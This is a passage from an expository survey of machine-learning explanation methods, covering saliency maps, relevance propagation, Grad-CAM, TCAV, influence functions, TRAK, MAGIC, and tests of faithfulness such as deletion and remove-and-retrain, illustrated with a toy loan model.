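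Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes noisy copies of the image, computes a saliency map for each and averages the maps. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In the loan model, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives (5, 6), the same answer as the Gaussian version of LIME at that width.

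The signs of the slopes matter here too. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging the signed slopes gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. If the software drops the signs before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any blurred model. For example, a pixel whose slope is +1 and −1 equally often gets an average of 0 with the signs and 1 without them.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody knew what the right map was. On a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients. This is evidence that the maps are easier to read, but not that they are more accurate, because SmoothGrad would also produce a tidier map for a network that did depend on scattered pixels. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to noisy copies of the image whose pixel values fall outside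 the valid range.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another approach passes the score itself back through the network instead of the slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as a quantity of "relevance" to divide among the inputs:

1. Run the network on the input and record the activity of every unit.
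2. Give the output unit a relevance equal to the score.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed (its activity times the weight of the connection).
4. Add up what each unit receives, and repeat step 3 for the layer below until the relevance reaches the pixels.

In symbols, unit *k* passes to unit *i* the amount

*R*(*i*←*k*) = *R*(*k*) × *aᵢwᵢₖ* / Σ*ₕ aₕwₕₖ*

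where *a* is a unit's activity, *w* is a weight, and the sum runs over all the units feeding *k*. The total relevance is the same in every layer. If positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the sum in the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous. One fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. Another is to divide positive and negative contributions separately and combine the results with fixed weights.

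Keeping the total constant isn't enough to make an explanation sensible, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a lender adds income and savings, so someone with an income of 3 and savings of −1 scores 2. A rule that splits the score in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring signs, would give income 1.5 and savings 0.5. These add up to 2, but savings appear to have raised the score when they lowered it. The formula above avoids this and gives 3 and −1.

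A more awkward problem is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and receive different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of small networks as an example:

A: ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))

B: ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

With *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, both networks return 1. In A, the final unit receives 3 from the first input and −1 from the second, so the formula assigns the inputs 1.5 and −0.5. B subtracts the constant one layer earlier, so its final unit receives 2 and −1, and the formula assigns 2 and −1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

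The discrepancy disappears if the constant is assigned its own share of the relevance. In both networks, the inputs then receive 3 and −1 and the constant receives −1, so the inputs' shares sum to 2 instead of the score of 1. The inputs' shares also equal gradient times input. Deng and colleagues report that relevance propagation with a small stabilising term always reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks. The treatment of constants probably explains why Sarpong and Commey list standard relevance propagation as independent of how a network is built, while Sundararajan and colleagues say it is not.

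Relevance maps separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, which an unsigned saliency map can't do. Bach and colleagues' maps of handwritten digits showed that the arc at the top of a 2 counted against reading it as a 6. Their maps of aeroplane photographs suggested that blue sky contributed to the classification. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the technique to images of tissue, showing evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue. It used different propagation rules for different layers, so the map depended on the choice of rules as well as on the network.

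### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image for learned patterns. Each pattern has its own feature map, a grid recording how strongly the pattern appears at each place. In the last convolutional layer, these patterns may be whole parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine that layer's feature maps as follows:

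1. Choose a class, such as "cat", and compute the slope of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the slopes over each map. This average is the map's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, and stretch the grid over the image.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's map for each class covers the right animal, while some sharper methods gave nearly identical pictures for both classes. Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5 percent when locating objects with a single guess, against 61.1 percent for a method based on saliency maps. But locating the object is different from finding what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also received credit, perhaps because the network did use it as evidence. A test that scores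 maps on how closely they stay on the butterfly would penalise that explanation even if it were correct.

A typical Grad-CAM grid has only 14 × 14 cells, so it can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether the network responded to its stripes or its ears. Step 4 also discards evidence against the class. Because step 2 averages over the image, a pattern that raises the score on the left and lowers it equally on the right gets a weight of zero and is left out of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason.

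To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the grid by a sharper map from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network. The combined picture shows the cat's stripes. However, Deng and colleagues cite a proof that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input image and doesn't reflect the decision. Its maps also look much the same after researchers replace the network's weights with random ones. The stripes may therefore be visible only because they are in the photograph.

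### How the attribution methods are related

The survey by Deng and colleagues shows that 14 attribution methods, including integrated gradients, relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, occlusion and Shapley values, differ mainly in how they distribute two kinds of effect. An independent effect comes from one feature alone, like the loan applicant's 2 points from income and 1 from savings. An interaction effect comes from several features jointly, like her 4 joint points. All the methods in this table give each feature its independent effect in full and differ only in what they do with the other 4 points:

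| Method, with baseline (0, 0) | Joint points to income | Joint points to savings | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | (10, 5) | 15 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | (6, 5) | 11 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | (4, 3) | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | (14/3, 7/3) | 7 |

Gradient times input assigns 12 joint points when there are only 4, and occlusion counts the 4 twice, which is a reason to reject both as ways of dividing up a score. There is no comparable reason to prefer one of the methods in the last two rows over the other.

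Sarpong and Commey reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 survey. They trace differences between methods to five choices that a user makes: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the way of perturbing inputs, and the rule for passing relevance back. They argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share these choices. This is a useful caution, because people often read such disagreements as a sign that the model is erratic. However, Deng and colleagues themselves warn that fitting many theoretical frameworks doesn't guarantee that a method is faithful in practice.

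### Concepts instead of pixels

All of these maps show where the evidence is, and the user has to guess what it is. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the network responded to the stripes, the outline or the colour. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed asking about such concepts directly. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with examples. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", it works as follows:

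1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures for comparison. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activity of every unit in one hidden layer. Each picture becomes a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector *v*.
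4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the slope of the "zebra" score along *v*. This is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activity, multiplied by *v* unit by unit and summed.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which this slope is positive.
6. Repeat with different sets of random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

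Suppose the layer has two units and *v*, the direction for "stripedness", is (0.8, 0.6). For one zebra photograph, the gradient at that layer is (3, −1), so the slope along *v* is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, and more stripedness would raise the zebra score. For another, the gradient is (−1, 1) and the slope is −0.2. If the slope is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each slope, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can also reach 0.9.

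The final test is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. When Kim and colleagues tested a well-known image network, "dotted" scored highly for zebras in one layer, but the test ruled that result out. "Striped" ranked first among the concepts that passed. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

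Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always right for one network and wrong to varying degrees for the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each relied on the captions. TCAV scores closely followed these results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. Kim and colleagues also showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people, who correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison between TCAV and saliency maps isn't quite even, since the participants had to interpret the maps, while Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV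 scores with the known answer themselves.

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. If the network recognises zebras partly by the dry grass around them, a test of stripes, dots and zigzags won't reveal that. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use on language models, learn directions without a list of concepts, but people then have to work out what the directions mean.

Concept directions also overlap. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions far from a right angle to each other. In the two-unit layer, suppose the direction for "dotted" is (0.6, 0.8), close to the striped direction of (0.8, 0.6). For the first zebra photograph, the slope along the dotted direction is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so dots seem to favour "zebra" as well. But removing the part shared with the striped direction leaves a component along (−0.6,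 0.8), where the slope is −2.6, so what is particular to dots lowers the score. Kim and colleagues address this by training the linear classifier on striped against dotted pictures instead of striped against random ones. The resulting direction shows which of the two concepts favours the class, but no longer shows whether either matters by itself.

Because TCAV relies on gradients, it can also miss a concept that matters. If a zebra's stripes have already saturated the class score, the slope along the striped direction may be zero, and the photograph won't raise the concept's TCAV score. An accurate linear classifier for a concept also doesn't show that the network uses that concept. Kim and colleagues could separate colours accurately at every layer they examined, whether or not colour mattered for a given class.

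Finally, the direction captures whatever distinguishes the example pictures from the random ones. Kim and colleagues built a direction for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the photographs wore suits. A high score for that direction could mean that the network responds to business clothing. To rule this out, an analyst would need photographs of CEOs dressed in other ways.

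## How can training examples explain a prediction?

Attributions and concept scores describe what a trained model responds to, but not where it learned to respond that way, which may be found in the training data. A loan officer who wants to understand a refusal could ask which past borrowers resemble the applicant, or which ones caused the model to give her a low score. The two groups can differ considerably, because a borrower may look just like the applicant and have had almost no effect on the model.

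### Examples that resemble the case

The simplest way to find similar examples is to measure the distance from the new case to every training example and show the nearest ones. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, so for images people often compare the activity of a hidden layer instead. Other methods summarise the whole dataset with prototypes and criticisms. Prototypes are representative examples, such as a typical borrower who repaid. Criticisms are unusual examples that the prototypes represent badly, such as a borrower with no income and large savings. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, point out that people also justify decisions by referring to familiar cases, but this does not show that such examples improve decisions.

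How closely a training example resembles an input is a poor guide to how it affected the model's prediction. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and estimated how each training image affected its prediction for a picture of a 7. Many of the training images of 7s made the model do worse on that picture. Koh and Liang also compared two models that sorted photographs into dogs and fish. One relied on pixel distance, and the training images that influenced its prediction were those close to the test image. The other was a neural network, and some of the training images that most helped it to recognise a fish were of dogs.

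### Retraining without an example

Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much it changed a prediction. The usual reference is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training the model again and recording how the prediction changes. Doing this for every image in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs, so researchers look for an estimate that needs only the trained model.

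To see how such an estimate works, suppose a model has one parameter, *θ*, and predicts that number for everybody. It learns from four labels, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of ½(*θ* − *y*)² for each label *y*. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so *θ* = 4. Leave-one-out retraining without the 10 gives *θ* = 2, a change of −2.

Koh and Liang's estimate uses the influence function, a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Instead of deleting the 10, imagine changing its weight gradually by an amount *ε*. The best *θ* is then

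*θ*(*ε*) = (4 + 10*ε*) / (1 + *ε*)

The 10 starts with a weight of ¼, so *ε* = −¼ removes it and gives *θ* = 2. A real network has no such formula for the whole curve, but we can still compute the slope at *ε* = 0 from the trained model. Here the slope is 6, so following the tangent from 0 to −¼ gives a change of 6 × (−¼) = −1.5.

In general, the slope depends on a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient of the example's loss lists how that loss changes as each parameter increases. For the 10 it is 4 − 10 = −6, so training on this example pushes *θ* upwards. At the minimum, the pushes from all the examples cancel out, so removing one example leaves a net push. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that measure how sharply the average loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse converts the push into the distance the parameters move before the pushes balance again. This distance is short if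 the loss curves sharply and long if it is nearly flat.

With *n* training examples, removing example *z* changes the parameters by about

(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *H* is the Hessian and ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient. In the tiny case *H* is 1, so the estimate is ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, as before. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a new case estimates the change in that loss:

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(new)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

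If the new case has a true value of 1, its gradient is 4 − 1 = 3 and the estimated change in loss is −4.5. The loss actually falls by 4, from 4.5 to 0.5, so the estimate correctly shows that the 10 was harmful for this case.

The estimate of −1.5 is smaller in magnitude than the true change of −2 because it uses the curvature from all four examples, although only three remain after the removal. Those three supply ¾ of the curvature, and −1.5 divided by ¾ is −2. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. For the mean of *n* labels, the estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so with 1,000 labels it is 0.1 percent too small.

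A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian by directly approximating the product of *H*⁻¹ and the new case's gradient for each prediction. They then multiplied the result by the gradient of each training example. On a linear classifier of digits, the estimates closely matched retraining. The theory assumes a loss with a single minimum that training has reached, so they also tested a convolutional network that broke both assumptions but had only 2,616 parameters. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

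### Do the estimates hold in deep networks?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores and retrained briefly without each one. They then compared the ranking by influence score with the ranking by measured effect, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and near 0 when they are unrelated. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss but 0.09 for one with a typical loss.

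Another factor was weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training. In a very small network, leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, leaving it out raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.69. A correlation over 40 images can easily be off by 0.15 through chance, which may explain some of these differences, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.22 is too large to explain that way.

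The reference was unreliable too. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But when Basu and colleagues trained the original model for longer on all the data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, which could easily exceed the effect of removing a single image. They suggested removing groups of images instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined how influence estimates are validated.

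Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that influence functions in deep networks approximate something other than retraining. According to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), they proposed using the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature. They also proposed replacing leave-one-out retraining as the target, since a network has many minima and each training run may end in a different one. Their target starts from the trained model and changes the weight of one example, while keeping the parameters and the outputs on the other examples close to what they were.

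An influence score may therefore estimate how the existing model would adjust to losing an example much better than it estimates what a new training run would produce. This difference explains the low correlations, but the explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know about retraining. For example, an applicant who asks whether the lender would have refused her if it had never recorded a certain borrower is asking about a model trained without him.

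### TracIn and representer points

TracIn avoids the Hessian by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient of the training example's loss by the gradient of the new case's loss and by the size of the training step. It then adds up the results across checkpoints. A positive total means that training on the example lowered the loss on the new case.

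Suppose the tiny model has checkpoints at *θ* = 0 and *θ* = 4 and the step size is 0.1. For the label 10 and a new case with a true value of 1, the product of the gradients is (−10) × (−1) = 10 at the first checkpoint and (−6) × 3 = −18 at the second. The total is 0.1 × (10 − 18) = −0.8. Training on the 10 helped at first by moving *θ* up from 0, but did harm later. An influence function uses only the final model, so it leaves out the early help. TracIn needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. It also treats the rest of the training run as fixed, although removing an example would change every later step.

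Representer points split a prediction into contributions from each training example. An example's contribution is its weight multiplied by its similarity to the new case, and the contributions add up to the model's output. In a neural network, the method measures similarity by comparing the activations that feed into the last layer. This takes little compute, but it ignores how the examples shaped the earlier layers.

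Bacha and George work through an exact version for linear regression. In their example, the correct rule adds two features, but only one training example has a non-zero second feature. If only the second feature is non-zero in a new case, that training example gets credit for the whole prediction. This seems right, but such shares don't generally show how the prediction would change if an example were removed. In the tiny model, the labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and each contributes a quarter of its value, so the prediction of 4 is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 2.5. The example labeled 3 has a positive share of 0.75, but removing it would raise the prediction to 4.33 because 3 is below the mean.

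### Datamodels, TRAK and how to score them

Datamodels estimate how each training example affects a prediction by retraining the model without some of the data. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on the new case. They fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. This is LIME with training examples in place of image patches. The method can take many thousands of training runs, but the same runs can be reused for every new case.

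TRAK estimates similar scores from far fewer models:

1. Train a network and compute the gradient of its output for every training example.
2. Compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers with a random projection.
3. Treat the compressed gradients as the features of a linear model, for which influence is easy to calculate.
4. Repeat with several networks and average the results.

With *k* networks, this takes one gradient per network for every training and test example. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) identifies the compression in step 2 as the main source of error when the compressed gradients are short.

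Researchers usually compare these methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), because thousands of leave-one-out runs require too much computation, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains. They retrain the model on perhaps a few hundred random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the scores of its examples to predict the model's output. The LDS is Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test cases. A method can score well by ranking the outputs correctly, even if the predicted changes are the wrong size.

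Adding up scores assumes that examples don't interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) considers an output that is 1 only if the data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any one group leaves the output at 1, so every leave-one-out score is zero, but removing groups 1 and 2 together changes it to 0. Occlusion failed in the same way for the applicant with both a high income and a guarantor.

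Random variation in training also affects the LDS. Two runs on the same subset can give different outputs because they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) showed that this randomness divides the correlation by about √(1 + *λ*/*R*), where *λ* is the variance from randomness divided by the variance from the choice of data, and *R* is the number of training runs per subset. Their median *λ* on CIFAR-10 was 3.43. By this formula, even a method that predicted the average output perfectly would score below 0.5 with one run per subset and below 0.8 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and correct for it, which lets researchers get the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer runs.

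### The best predictions so far

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the same training set always produces the same model. Their method, also called MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to compute exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed the output. It needs no approximate Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. With a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. But MAGIC still follows a tangent, so it would give −1.5 rather than −2 in the tiny model, and its LDS falls as more data are removed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured its LDS on CIFAR-10 as 0.91 with 1 percent removed and 0.78 with 5 percent.

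Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text:

| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Splits training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with a compact approximation of the Hessian | 0.257 |
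| TrackStar | Influence function on compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC does outperform the other methods, but its lead probably makes them look weaker than they are. TRAK and EK-FAC estimate what would happen on average over many training runs, so they can't predict the peculiarities of one run. In a similar test, Vary and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC by averaging the attributions from ten models and the outputs of five training runs per subset. Explaining a decision by a model already in use requires knowing the effect on that particular model. A developer deciding what data to collect for the next version would care more about the average effect.

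MAGIC is also slow when there are many predictions to explain. Explaining each one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one processor for CIFAR-10, while the computation needed for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of predictions. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried to cover 500 test images with fewer backward passes by combining images in each pass. With 100 passes instead of 500, the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.45.

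The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a proportionate effect, and developers may have to alter their usual settings to make it so. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a model with 86 million parameters when one small constant in the optimiser was 10⁻⁶. With the constant at zero, the scores were not finite numbers, and at 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic. MAGIC also requires a full record of the training run, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

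### Which part of a training image mattered?

An influential photograph may contain a sheep, a dog and a field, and its score doesn't show which of these affected the model. Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, combines training-data attribution with a saliency map:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters for the test image and for each training image.
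2. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test image's gradient. A high score means that training on either image would change the network in much the same way.
3. For a high-scoring or low-scoring training image, compute how the score changes with each pixel, and show the result as a map.

They chose the cosine because it takes less computation than influence functions, which require inverting a Hessian, and because it did best in an earlier comparison on three basic tests for explanations by similar examples. In their experiments, ordinary influence functions gave less satisfactory results. A known problem is that the same mislabelled or unusual images tend to rank highest for many different test images.

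In one experiment, Bacha and George added a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without it for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified photographs, but it couldn't have revealed the cause because that photograph had no red square. The training images that most influenced the prediction were of sheep with the square, and the maps of those images highlighted it. This is a clear advantage over explanations that use only the test image, although Bacha and George had planted the fault and knew what to look for.

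They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pairs of training and test images. They kept only the top-ranked pixels of each training image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network on the result for one step. Keeping the top 20 percent lowered the test image's loss by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20 percent raised it by 0.08. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70 percent. The test shows that the maps find pixels that matter for one more step of training, but not that the same pixels mattered during the original run.

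### Finding bad training data

Influence scores have a more practical use in checking datasets for wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 percent of 4,147 emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking the emails one by one. They ranked the emails by self-influence, the estimated rise in the model's loss on an email if it had been trained without that email. Checking the emails in this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than ranking them by the model's loss or checking at random.

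In the tiny model, the 10 has a self-influence of ¼ × (−6)² = 9, while no other label exceeds 2.25. The score would be the same whether the 10 was a typing error or a correct record of an unusual case, so a person still has to check. Deleting every high-scoring example could remove the only data on a rare group.

Influence can also show that a group is badly represented in the training data. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model made many mistakes on other children. Its coefficient for being a child didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times as influential on the prediction for one misclassified child as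 the next most influential of about 20,000 patients.

Poisoned data are examples that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Koh and Liang used influence to poison the training data of the network that sorted dogs from fish. They attacked each test image separately. Changing one training image, too slightly for a person to see, reversed the prediction for 57 percent of the test images. Changing ten per target reversed all but one of the 591 predictions. The same calculation can help a defender trace a wrong prediction to the poisoned examples behind it, but the defender has to notice the prediction first. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tests this kind of tracing on data that contain poisoned examples. For each test case, it checks how highly a method ranks the 50 poisoned examples that belong to the same class.

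Duplicates are harder to find by removing one example at a time, because each copy makes up for the loss of the other. If the tiny model's data contain the 10 twice, the mean is 5.2. Removing one copy lowers the mean by 1.2, but removing both lowers it by 3.2, more than twice as much. In a flexible network that has memorised an example, removing one copy might change almost nothing. Comparing the examples directly is a simpler way to find exact copies and doesn't require a model.

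## Do the explanations describe the model truly?

The applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1 scored 7 on the loan model. The attribution methods described so far explain that score with different pairs of numbers:

| Method | Income | Savings | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 5 | Points gained per unit if the feature rises slightly |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 5 | Points the feature would supply if the slope at her position held all the way from zero |
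| Occlusion | 6 | 5 | Points lost if this feature alone returns to the average |
| Shapley values | 4 | 3 | Change in score when the feature takes its real value, averaged over all orders of adding features |
| Integrated gradients | 4.67 | 2.33 | Points gained through the feature as both rise together from the average |

Each number is correct for the quantity in the last column and is wrong only when used to answer a question about a different quantity. If the applicant wants to know what would happen if her savings fell to the average, occlusion gives the right answer, 5 points. If she wants to know whether a little more income would help more than a little more savings, the gradient shows that they would help equally. Software can mislead users when it labels all of these numbers "feature importance" and leaves them to guess which question each one answers.

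Nobody can check the numbers in an explanation of a real network against a short formula. The explanation may fail because the software badly estimated the quantity it reports, or because that quantity isn't what the user wanted to know. Most tests of faithfulness don't distinguish between these two failures.

### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all of them thought the sizes of the numbers assigned to features weren't comparable between methods, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen two explanations of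 the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing and another in which it counted against.

The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One network used seven features to sort criminal defendants into high and low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of those features were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. On a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than a tenth of the time among the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

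Some of this disagreement is harmless. On tables of numbers, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but gradients and integrated gradients disagreed strongly. We should expect this from the loan model, because gradients and SmoothGrad measure rates, in points per unit, while the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline. A feature at its baseline value contributes nothing, however steep the slope. The methods disagreed even about a logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read. So a mismatch between a rate and a contribution is not evidence that either method has failed.

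How people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants picked KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time and gradient times input 7 percent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it came out. In another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition, which is a poor reason when looking for faults, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

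*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, to a degree the developer sets. This would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it changes the model to suit the explanations, and agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two methods that both miss an interaction between features will agree and mislead the user in the same way.

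### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

A deletion test removes features in the order of their attributions and records how fast the score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the score rise quickly. In the loan model, removing income first takes the score from 7 to 1 and then 0, while removing savings first takes it from 7 to 2 and then 0. Ranking income first is therefore better. Four of the five methods in the table do so, and they pass equally well even though they give income anything from 4 to 10 points, because these tests check only the order of the attributions.

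Deletion tests have a further problem on images, because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the useful information was still there, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar. A steep fall in a deletion test may have the same cause.

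They proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute the explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random. A better ranking should cause a larger fall.

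Hooker and colleagues ran this test on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Squaring the scores, which moves pixels with strongly negative scores to the top of the ranking, lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. Two versions of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the map from each noisy copy of the image before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance across the maps.

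### What retraining changes

One objection is that the retrained network isn't the one the user wanted explained. Hooker and colleagues accepted this but argued that a fall in accuracy after retraining still shows that the removed pixels were probably informative to the original network. Their test on synthetic data shows that the original and retrained models can respond differently to the same removal. They generated data with 16 features, all sharing the same noise, and only four of them also carried a signal about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 noise-only features on top. Removing these from the trained linear model quickly ruined its accuracy, but with retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

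Hooker and colleagues concluded that deletion without retraining can reward a completely wrong ranking. But a linear model fitted to these data can use the twelve features to measure the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model relied on them, while a retrained model could cancel the noise using the four signal features alone. ROAR therefore comes closer to measuring which features can't be removed from the data without losing accuracy. Deletion measures what the trained model relies on, although unfamiliar inputs distort the result.

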